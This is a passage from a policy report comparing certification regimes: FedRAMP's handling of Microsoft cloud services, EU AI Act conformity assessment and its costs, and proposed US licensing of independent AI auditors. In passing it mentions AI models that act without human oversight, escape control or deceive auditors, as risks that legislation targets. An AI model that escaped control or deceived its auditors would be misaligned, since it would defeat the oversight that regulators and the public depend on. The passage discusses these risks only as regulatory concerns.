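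Other changes also affected the speed of approvals, in both directions. The government gave AI services priority, which probably brought in OpenAI and Perplexity sooner than a change of rules alone would have. But FedRAMP lost money and staff, and a government shutdown interrupted its reviews from 1 October to mid-November 2025. According to *GSA to reinstate FedRAMP director, taps Treasury CIO for 3 roles* (Robles, 2026), GSA was also preparing to reinstate FedRAMP's director in August 2026, just as 20x opened to the public.

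The rise in approvals therefore shows that reassigning staff and narrowing reviews can clear a queue, as happened with FIPS 140, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the sponsor rule. Evidence on that comes from the much smaller group of 20x firms, some of which might have found sponsors eventually. A better test would compare the number of first-time government suppliers that win approval in 2027, when anyone can apply without a sponsor, with the number in fiscal 2023, before the board's route closed.

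### The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email

FedRAMP's approval did not prevent one of the most serious recent breaches of government email. In mid-2023 hackers linked to China broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The service admits users whose login tokens have a valid digital signature, and the hackers forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. They read the email of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion (CSRB)*. They also took about 60,000 emails from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*.

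The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel, investigated the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack and concluded that it "was preventable and should never have occurred". Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, quotes the board's finding that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and its reference to a "cascade" of avoidable errors.

Some of the stolen government email was on GCC, a version of Microsoft's cloud for government customers that FedRAMP had approved. The intrusion reached 22 organisations worldwide, so the weakness was not confined to that version. An assessment of one service may miss a failure in how the whole company protects its keys. A single breach cannot show whether approved services are safer than unapproved ones, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of their breach rates.

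### Whether FedRAMP could refuse Microsoft

Agencies were already using another Microsoft product, GCC High, while reviewers had doubts about it. ProPublica reconstructed the case from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 and deployed it, and FedRAMP received the product for central review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data was encrypted as it moved between servers. Former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied these, but that Microsoft never provided enough detail, even for its email service, which they asked about first. John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, replied that there was no standard for such diagrams. Microsoft maintains that it supplied comprehensive documentation.

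Microsoft had hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged these private reports because it knew assessors might not want to criticise a paying client openly. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully examine. FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective plan that could have ended in the loss of its accreditation, a rare example of a certifier disciplining a tester.

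In October 2023 FedRAMP ended its review of Microsoft's product and told the company to start again if it still wanted approval. By then FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours on the product over three and a half years. That December the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, took Microsoft's side at a meeting with FedRAMP. She had authorised the product herself, and her department could not easily stop using it.

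A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the many services in GCC High. The team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The team explained in its summary that refusing approval would affect the agencies already using GCC High. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had never received the team's criticisms and that it had since met the conditions.

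GCC High was therefore on sale for most of the four years and eight months that its review took. FedRAMP's public list helped to advertise it by showing it as "in process", and defence contractors adopted it too. A competitor without a sponsor could not have sold to agencies this way. By the time FedRAMP had enough evidence to refuse approval, doing so would have disrupted the government more than it hurt Microsoft.

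One case cannot show that FedRAMP would always back down. GCC High was unusually large, and ProPublica relies partly on former staff who had lost the argument over approval. But the reviewers tried to refuse GCC High with the White House's backing, and FedRAMP still approved it. Microsoft also hired Rogers in 2025 but denies any connection between her hiring and the approval.

FedRAMP now has less capacity for such a dispute. ProPublica reports that it has about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, the whole staff has about 48,000 hours. Spending 480 hours on each of the 144 services approved in fiscal 2025 would take about 69,000. Most services need far less attention than GCC High, but few could get as much.

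GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide. That leaves more of the security review to agencies, many of which lack the staff to do it thoroughly. In June 2026 GAO recommended that the State Department, the VA and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

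## The EU AI Act: conformity assessment for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, covers anyone who sells a high-risk AI system in the EU, to public or private buyers, whereas FedRAMP covers only cloud services that US agencies buy. The Act requires a conformity assessment before the sale, but most makers may do it themselves. An outside assessment is compulsory mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already needed one.

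### Which systems need an assessment

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (such as credit), law enforcement, migration, and justice. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that requires an outside assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I. These laws cover lifts, toys, medical devices and other goods.

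The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the product group in July 2026. AI that only adds convenience or checks quality no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct scope, so AI in machines will face similar rules under machinery law.

The table takes the assessment routes from *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide on an independent website, and the dates from the amended law. "Provider" is the Act's word for the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market.

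| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

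A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU government has designated to carry out third-party assessments. A provider can skip conformity assessment if it decides that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only sorts files, but it must still document its reasons and register the system.

### From design to CE mark

Suppose a ten-person firm wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. It would go through these steps:

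1. It classifies the system. Annex III covers recruitment, and because the software builds profiles of people, the firm cannot claim that the risk is insignificant.
2. It looks for likely harms while it designs the software. If most past hires in its training data were men, for example, the software may rank women too low, so the firm tests for this and corrects it.
3. It adds an automatic log and a way for recruiters to override a ranking.
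4. It writes the technical documentation and instructions for employers, and sets up a quality management system. This is a set of written procedures for testing, handling data, making changes and dealing with complaints.
5. It assesses itself under the Act's internal control procedure. It checks the quality system against the law, checks the documentation against each requirement, and confirms that it really developed the software as documented.
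6. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark that signals compliance with EU law, and registers the system in an EU database.

After the sale it has to monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

The firm assesses its own software before selling it, so it doesn't have to queue for an outside assessor. But employers learn little from the CE mark, because a careless rival can sign the same declaration at lower cost.

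The Act handles changes to products better than FIPS 140 or the Common Criteria. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but according to VDE, a German technical association, a provider can avoid one by planning and documenting the change in advance. The hiring firm could document that it will retrain the software every month and release each new version only if men and women pass the first screening at similar rates. If it later made the software reject applicants automatically, it would probably need a new assessment.

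If the firm sold face recognition for stadiums instead, it would at present need a notified body to assess its product. The body would examine the quality system and the documentation, and could ask for the training data and run its own tests. The certificate would last up to four years. Under Article 43, the provider may choose any notified body, so it could look for a lenient one, as a vendor can when choosing a security laboratory. For systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority carries out the assessment instead.

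The Omnibus added an exception for some of the largest companies. When a company builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, or a very large online platform includes a biometric system, the Commission becomes responsible for the outside assessment. It delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw the job if the body does it badly. The provider still pays, but it no longer hires the assessor. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors included a similar change. The exception covers few systems, but where it applies, big companies lose the choice of assessor that small companies keep.

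### What compliance costs

Andrea Renda and colleagues at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced the best-known cost estimates in a 2021 study for the Commission. They took a reference system that cost €170,000 to develop, estimated how many hours each requirement would take, and multiplied the hours by a wage rate.

| Requirement | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 |
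| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is about 17 per cent of development costs. A firm without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it.

The dispute was mostly about that second set of figures. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, calculated in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, and that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The €400,000 is almost exactly the highest set-up cost plus one year's maintenance (€401,400). CEPS replied that the 17 per cent applied only to high-risk systems at firms that were not already doing any of the required work. Many firms already had a quality system. The Commission put the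 cost of compliance much lower, at €6,000 to €7,000 for the same reference system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification.

CEPS was right that the critics' total was inflated. But its assumption that firms already do much of the work fits established firms better than new ones. A maker of medical devices has had a quality system for years, and adding AI to it might cost little. The ten-person hiring firm has none, so by CEPS's figures its first year would cost €222,000 to €359,000, close to the $200,000 certificate in the first section's example. Maintenance would also cost less per system for firms with more systems. A firm with 20 high-risk systems would pay about €3,600 a year for each, while a firm with one would pay the full €71,400.

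All these figures are forecasts based on the Commission's 2021 proposal, not the final law, and no provider has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission a newer range of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems. This is in line with the CEPS total, but it comes second-hand from a trade site.

The number of firms affected is uncertain too. The Commission assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk. When the German initiative appliedAI surveyed 113 European AI start-ups in 2022, a third thought that theirs would be, though start-ups worried about regulation were probably more likely to answer. appliedAI then classified 106 business uses of AI and judged 18 per cent to be high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, but could not place the other 40 per cent. A firm may therefore have to pay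 a lawyer to find out whether its system is high-risk, even if it turns out not to be.

### Relief for small firms

The most valuable concession is for the quality system, the largest item in CEPS's estimate. The original Act let only microenterprises, with fewer than ten staff, meet some of the quality-system requirements in a simplified way. The Omnibus extended this to all small and medium-sized firms, which EU law defines as having fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets. A firm generally does not qualify if another company owns at least a quarter of it, because it then has a "partner" or "linked" enterprise. EU rules make some allowance for venture capital funds, but a start-up with a large corporate investor could lose the concession.

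Small firms may also use a shorter form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept that form. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-caps", firms with fewer than 750 staff, so that a growing company does not lose all its concessions at once. But the Commission still has to produce the form and the guidelines for simplified quality systems, and the regulation sets no deadline for either.

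Notified bodies must reduce their fees for small firms in proportion to size. This could backfire if assessors are scarce, because a private notified body with more applicants than it can take earns less from a discounted client than from a large one, and the Act does not require it to take the small client first.

Each member state must also set up a regulatory sandbox, which small firms can use free of charge. Participating firms receive a report that can speed up their conformity assessment. The Omnibus postponed the deadline for opening these sandboxes by a year, to 2 August 2027, four months before the rules for Annex III systems begin. Spain selected 12 high-risk systems for an early pilot in 2025, and its AI agency, AESIA, has published practical guides, including *Conformity assessment guideline*. Twelve systems in one country are too few to show whether sandboxes make compliance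 cheaper, and the other concessions have had no real use because the obligations they ease do not yet apply.

Fines are also lower for small firms. Breaking the high-risk rules can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small firms, and now for small mid-caps, the maximum is whichever is lower. A firm with €2 million in revenue would pay at most €60,000, much less than CEPS's estimate of the cost of setting up a quality system. If the fine were the only penalty, the firm might save money by ignoring the law, but the authorities can also order its product off the market.

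### How a standard replaces an outside assessor

The Act's requirements are general. For instance, a system needs an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law does not say how to measure it. European standards bodies fill in such details at the Commission's request. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. A firm that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities treat it as complying with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

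An outside assessor's judgement matters most when the law is vague, and a detailed standard leaves less to judge. A biometrics provider that applies harmonised standards in full may therefore assess itself instead of using a notified body. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice. The amended Act lets them keep it if they also apply harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the requirements for high-risk AI.

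Biometrics providers cannot yet avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026. By then one standard had appeared and the rest were still in development. The Commission announced the citation of that standard, EN 18286:2026, on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers the quality management system but not accuracy, training data or human oversight, so following it does not remove the need for a notified body. Further delays to the remaining standards would prolong firms' dependence on outside assessors.

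Firms that prepared early may have to redo some work. Many have bought certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but the European Commission compared it with the Act and ruled it unsuitable, partly because the two define "risk" differently. The Commission could write its own specifications to replace missing standards, but it told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. Guidance would help firms understand the law but would not let a biometrics provider assess itself.

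### Who writes the standards

The standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the membership list shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them. The committee's code of conduct also bars participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent.

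The Commission holds no official statistics either. It pointed to a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That weakens the complaint somewhat, but the results are on an internal platform, and an independent may be a consultant for AI companies, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to name their clients. A count of members also does not show who drafts the text.

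Small firms have a formal role in standard-setting through Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents them. It chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. That group produced the one AI standard that firms can now use. The association receives about €1.65 million a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind, including AI, which is as much as a large AI company could spend on a handful of engineers.

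The rush to finish the standards may have reduced small firms' influence on them. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the standards bodies allowed drafts to skip the final vote if a public consultation went well, and asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active. Companies that could spare an expert from the start have an advantage in such groups. But delay also hurts small firms, because wherever a standard is missing, they must work out on their own what the law requires.

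The Commission refused to apply its own conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, arguing that they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and that standards need industry's technical knowledge. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. The Ombudsman concluded that the Commission reviews the finished standards properly, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

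### Who gains from the delay

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026 for Annex III uses and from August 2027 for AI in products. The Omnibus postponed the first date by 16 months and the second by a year, because the standards and national authorities were not ready. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time.

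The delay gives every firm longer to prepare, but it most helps those that get their systems on sale before the rules begin. Those systems do not have to comply until their design changes significantly. The Omnibus clarified that the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model, which need no certification. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on the market without an assessment, while a rival launched in January 2028 has to pay for one. Systems meant for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

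The exemption resembles the treatment of old FIPS 140-2 modules, which agencies could keep using while newcomers waited for certificates. It should matter less for AI because few AI products can go long without a significant change. The exemption may last longest for simple systems in slow-moving markets, such as credit scoring, where established suppliers are strongest.

### How many notified bodies there are

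Governments had probably designated few, if any, bodies for AI by December 2026, though the regulation gives no count. The European Commission had cited delays in designating them as one reason for the Omnibus. Governments also had no common list of codes for describing what each body was competent to assess until the Omnibus supplied one in July 2026.

The codes cover both the type of product and the type of technology. A maker of software that reads X-rays would need a body with codes for medical devices and for machine learning on images. If the software also used a language model to write a report for the doctor, the body would probably need the code for generative AI as well. Requiring all the relevant codes should keep unqualified assessors out, but it also leaves fewer bodies able to assess unusual products, which often come from new firms.

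To increase capacity, the Omnibus lets bodies already approved under the product laws assess AI in those products, if their approval included checks of their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body can file one application covering several product laws and, where the product law allows, combine it with its application under that law.

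The rules for AI in products begin on 2 August 2028, about six months after the application deadline. The recital that explains the temporary power describes it as lasting 18 months, which would end it in January 2028, although the article itself sets no end date. If the power does end then, a body that applies just before the deadline may have no power to assess AI when manufacturers need assessments.

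### The shortage in medical devices

The EU had such a shortage after its 2017 regulation on medical devices required every notified body to apply for a new designation under stricter rules. Applications opened in November 2017, and the first body received its designation in January 2019, about 14 months later. At that pace, a body that applied for AI designation in January 2028 would receive it in March 2029, about eight months after the AI rules begin to apply.

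The device regulation took effect in May 2021, a year late because of the pandemic. Only about 20 bodies were designated by then, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications and the bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. More than 17,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. At their existing pace, the bodies expected to have issued about 7,000 new ones by then.

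In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, manufacturers reported that certification took 13 to 18 months on average, about twice as long as before. More than half planned to drop products, and about 15 per cent of the small firms had no notified body. The survey probably overstates the damage, because the association was campaigning for more time and manufacturers may not carry out their plans. But the Commission's own figures leave little doubt that the notified bodies could not have met the deadline.

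In March 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided that the maker had applied for a new certificate by May 2024. The extension kept existing products available to patients, but firms with new devices still had to get certificates under the new rules and compete for the same assessors. This seemingly unintended effect is the clearest European example of entrenchment through a shortage of assessors.

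Most software that helps to diagnose or treat patients must be assessed by a notified body under the device regulation, so AI in it is high-risk under the AI Act. The Act's rules for AI in products begin in August 2028, between the two extended deadlines for older devices. Notified bodies will then have to add AI requirements to their work on new devices while they finish assessing the last of the old ones. *EU implements new rules on uniform procedural requirements for notified body assessments* (Roy, 2026) describes the common procedures that the Commission set in May 2026 for notified bodies that assess devices, to give manufacturers more certainty. These procedures may make waiting times easier to predict, but they do not add assessors.

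Most high-risk AI will avoid the shortage of outside assessors because providers assess it themselves. The shortage would affect biometrics and AI in products. It would affect small medical software firms most, since many have no older device to sell while they wait.

### General-purpose models

Unlike high-risk systems, general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, need no conformity assessment or CE mark under the Act. Each provider must document its model, summarise the training data and adopt a policy on copyright. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft.

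Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. A provider that follows the Code therefore has less legal protection than a hiring firm that follows a cited standard.

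The Code's provisions for outside checks are looser than those in product law. It asks providers of the riskiest models to have independent evaluators test them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone qualified. The provider chooses the evaluators. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the provider must also divide responsibility for risk among separate internal roles for oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

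The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Because providers do not need its approval before they release a model, a small staff limits inspections but does not delay releases. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

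The Code's heaviest duties fall on the largest developers, so it is unlikely to protect them from smaller rivals. They could instead gain an advantage over the firms that build on their models. A start-up that makes a hiring tool from a large company's model cannot complete its own assessment without information about that model. The Omnibus requires model suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide, and makes a breach punishable by a fine. But a company that sells a finished system, such as a chatbot, can avoid the duty to help by stating clearly that nobody may turn the system into a high-risk one. It can then sell its own hiring tool, with full access to the documentation that its competitors lack.

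## Licensed auditors for frontier AI in the United States

The EU's Code of Practice asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in outside evaluators, but each developer picks its own. Several American proposals would have the government license the evaluators first. Supporters call these private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Weil (2026) describes two versions of the idea in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets", in which AI developers must pay for oversight by private regulators that governments license and hold accountable. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who compares the arrangement to bank supervision, argued for a version called "private governance". Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

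Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that fixed rules quickly become outdated. A law listing ten tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, for example, might be out of date within a year. Unlike a security laboratory, an IVO would propose its own tests, and the government would set only the required result. Fathom expects competition among IVOs to improve their methods. This assumes that developers will hire the IVO with the best tests, which critics doubt.

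### Who the FRONTIER Act would cover

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures cover the past three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
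|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report on each new model by its release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
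| Very large | Also has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed IVO for continuing assessment |

A safety framework explains how the developer finds and reduces catastrophic risks. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model helps make a weapon, acts harmfully without real human oversight, or escapes control.

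The yearly auditor and the IVO would do different jobs. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether each model could help with biological weapons. The yearly auditor, who needs no licence, would check that the company ran the tests. The IVO would judge whether the tests could catch a dangerous model and whether the company's safeguards were adequate.

The IVO's standard requires a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with benefits of $20 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe would pass, because its expected loss is $1 billion. A rival with the same risk but benefits of $500 million would fail. Benefits usually grow with the number of users, but some risks, such as a hostile state stealing the model, may not. The standard could therefore allow a popular model to carry more risk than a less popular one, unless regulators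 write rules to prevent it.

### How an assessment would work

The bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to run the scheme, which would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies for a licence with a plan that describes its tests, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.
2. A very large developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
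3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists weaknesses and recommends fixes.
4. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

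An IVO must file a new report within seven days of learning something that overturns an earlier finding. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under this system, unlike in security certification, the IVO assesses the company instead of one version of a product, and a model needs no approval before release. A new developer would therefore not have to pay salaries for two years while waiting for a certificate, or get a new certificate for each improvement. Step 3 also addresses a weakness of the Common Criteria, under which vendors could privately fix or drop a flawed feature until the product passed.

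### Who would check the auditors

The bill bars the developer and its yearly auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee cannot depend on the result. It leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for the IVO's work, which matters more, to the Under Secretary, who has 180 days to write them. Those rules must require IVOs to report their funding sources, and an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry.

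The bill does not stop a developer from choosing and paying its IVO, or from moving to a more lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for the business of the firms whose securities they rated. The earlier evidence from payment terminals and pollution audits suggests this danger is real. It may be worse for AI because each IVO would have few clients. If three IVOs had two clients each, an IVO that lost one would lose half its income.

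The main penalty for a bad IVO is losing its licence. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if, for example, models that the IVO verified prove inadequately protected, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes that the developer did not make. These rules are stricter on paper than those for security laboratories, which seem never to have lost a licence over a bad evaluation. But with only three IVOs, revoking one licence would leave a third of the developers without an auditor, so an official might hesitate, as FedRAMP did over Microsoft's GCC High.

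Lawsuits would add little pressure on IVOs. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. This protection does not cover the developer. Without it, one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt a new IVO, which would probably discourage anyone from starting one. But it also means that an IVO can be careless without being liable for the harm that results.

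GAO would report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps new ones out and how independent they are, but it could only make recommendations. The bill delays the assessments until one year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO able to take on a client. This avoids requiring an assessment before anyone can do one, but licensing one small IVO would begin the one-year period for every very large developer.

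Capacity may be the scheme's weakest point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features standard in more established industries. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks that could withstand deception. The FRONTIER Act calls for continuing assessment from the start. The independence rule may also exclude many qualified people, because much of the expertise on frontier models is inside the companies that build them.

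### Emergency orders and penalties

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, regardless of its developer's size. The order could cover training and internal use as well as public release.

A provisional order could last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. Once the order was issued, the developer could ask for a hearing. The Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding. Courts could not review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

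Breaking an emergency order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who broke one wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Failing to report, publish a framework or hire an auditor could cost up to $1 million a day.

A month's suspension would hurt a small developer with one model more than a company with several. But the Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets the conditions written into it, so a newcomer would at least know what it had to do.

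### What changed from the June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in early June. It required every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire a licensed IVO for an audit twice a year. The table applies both texts to four invented companies, all of which have trained a model above the computing threshold.

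| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue, three years | AI spending, three years | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded start-up | $100 million | $150 million | $3 billion | No audit | Yearly audit |
| Modest spender | $600 million | $1.2 billion | $800 million | Licensed audit twice a year | No audit |
| Challenger | $2 billion | $4 billion | $8 billion | Licensed audit twice a year | Yearly audit |
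| Giant | $20 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion | Licensed audit twice a year | Yearly audit and licensed assessment at least twice a year |

Under the new thresholds, challengers still well behind the leaders no longer need a licensed audit. But firms that spend heavily before they earn much now need a yearly audit, and a serious new competitor would probably be one of these firms.

The June draft gave the licensing job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, and authorised $100 million a year for it for three years. But the FRONTIER Act authorises no money, and its only fees pay for the register of developers. An under-funded office would review applications slowly, as the queues for FIPS 140 and FedRAMP showed, which would mean fewer IVOs.

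The FRONTIER Act also drops the draft's protection for whistleblowers, who are one of the few checks on an auditor paid by the company it audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticised the omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. Employees could still report a serious incident confidentially, as any member of the public could, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

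The draft would have expired after three years and barred states from regulating the development of any AI model. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, but it overrides state law in only three areas, all concerning catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets of the override. The Illinois bill also requires independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A single federal rule helps small developers more than large ones, because small developers have fewer lawyers to keep up with several sets of rules.

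### Whether the FRONTIER Act would entrench the largest developers

The direct cost is unlikely to keep anyone out. A developer at the bottom of the top tier spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI. If its IVO charged $20 million a year, a hundred times the price of the certificate in the first section's example, the fee would be 0.6 per cent of that spending. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter argued that the spending threshold lets smaller innovators build technology instead of dealing with red tape. The text largely supports this, since a company that has never trained a model above the threshold has no duties.

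A shortage of IVOs could do more damage. When the scheme starts, the largest existing developers would have a year to hire one, but a developer that reached the top tier later would have only 90 days. If every IVO were busy and the newcomer needed four more months, it could face fines of up to $120 million, although an official might well choose not to impose them.

The bill defines an assessment as a review of a very large developer, so a smaller developer could hire a licensed IVO but could not get an official assessment. If banks or government agencies began to require official assessments from their suppliers, only the largest developers would qualify. The bill could avoid this by letting smaller developers volunteer for assessment.

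The largest companies would probably influence the standard too, because frameworks have to draw on widely accepted industry approaches and the leading developers have the most experience writing frameworks. But a rival can copy a published framework, unlike a technical standard that only one company's product can meet.

King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the FRONTIER Act the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not fix technical standards in law. Critics in the industry had objected to the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. This suggests that at least some of the industry saw the audits as a burden, although the largest companies could dislike a rule and still gain from it.

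### Connecticut, California, Virginia and the Anthropic bill

Connecticut is the furthest along. Governor Ned Lamont signed its AI law on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). From July 2027 to June 2030, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs for a voluntary pilot. Each applicant chooses which risks to evaluate and proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with measurable targets, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). One IVO might verify that chatbots do not expose private data, and another that AI models do not cause physical injuries.

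A developer that passes can show the verification to a court if somebody sues it over a kind of injury or property damage that the IVO checked for. It cannot do this in a case that the state brings, or if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored a required fix. The verification is evidence for a jury to weigh and does not block the lawsuit.

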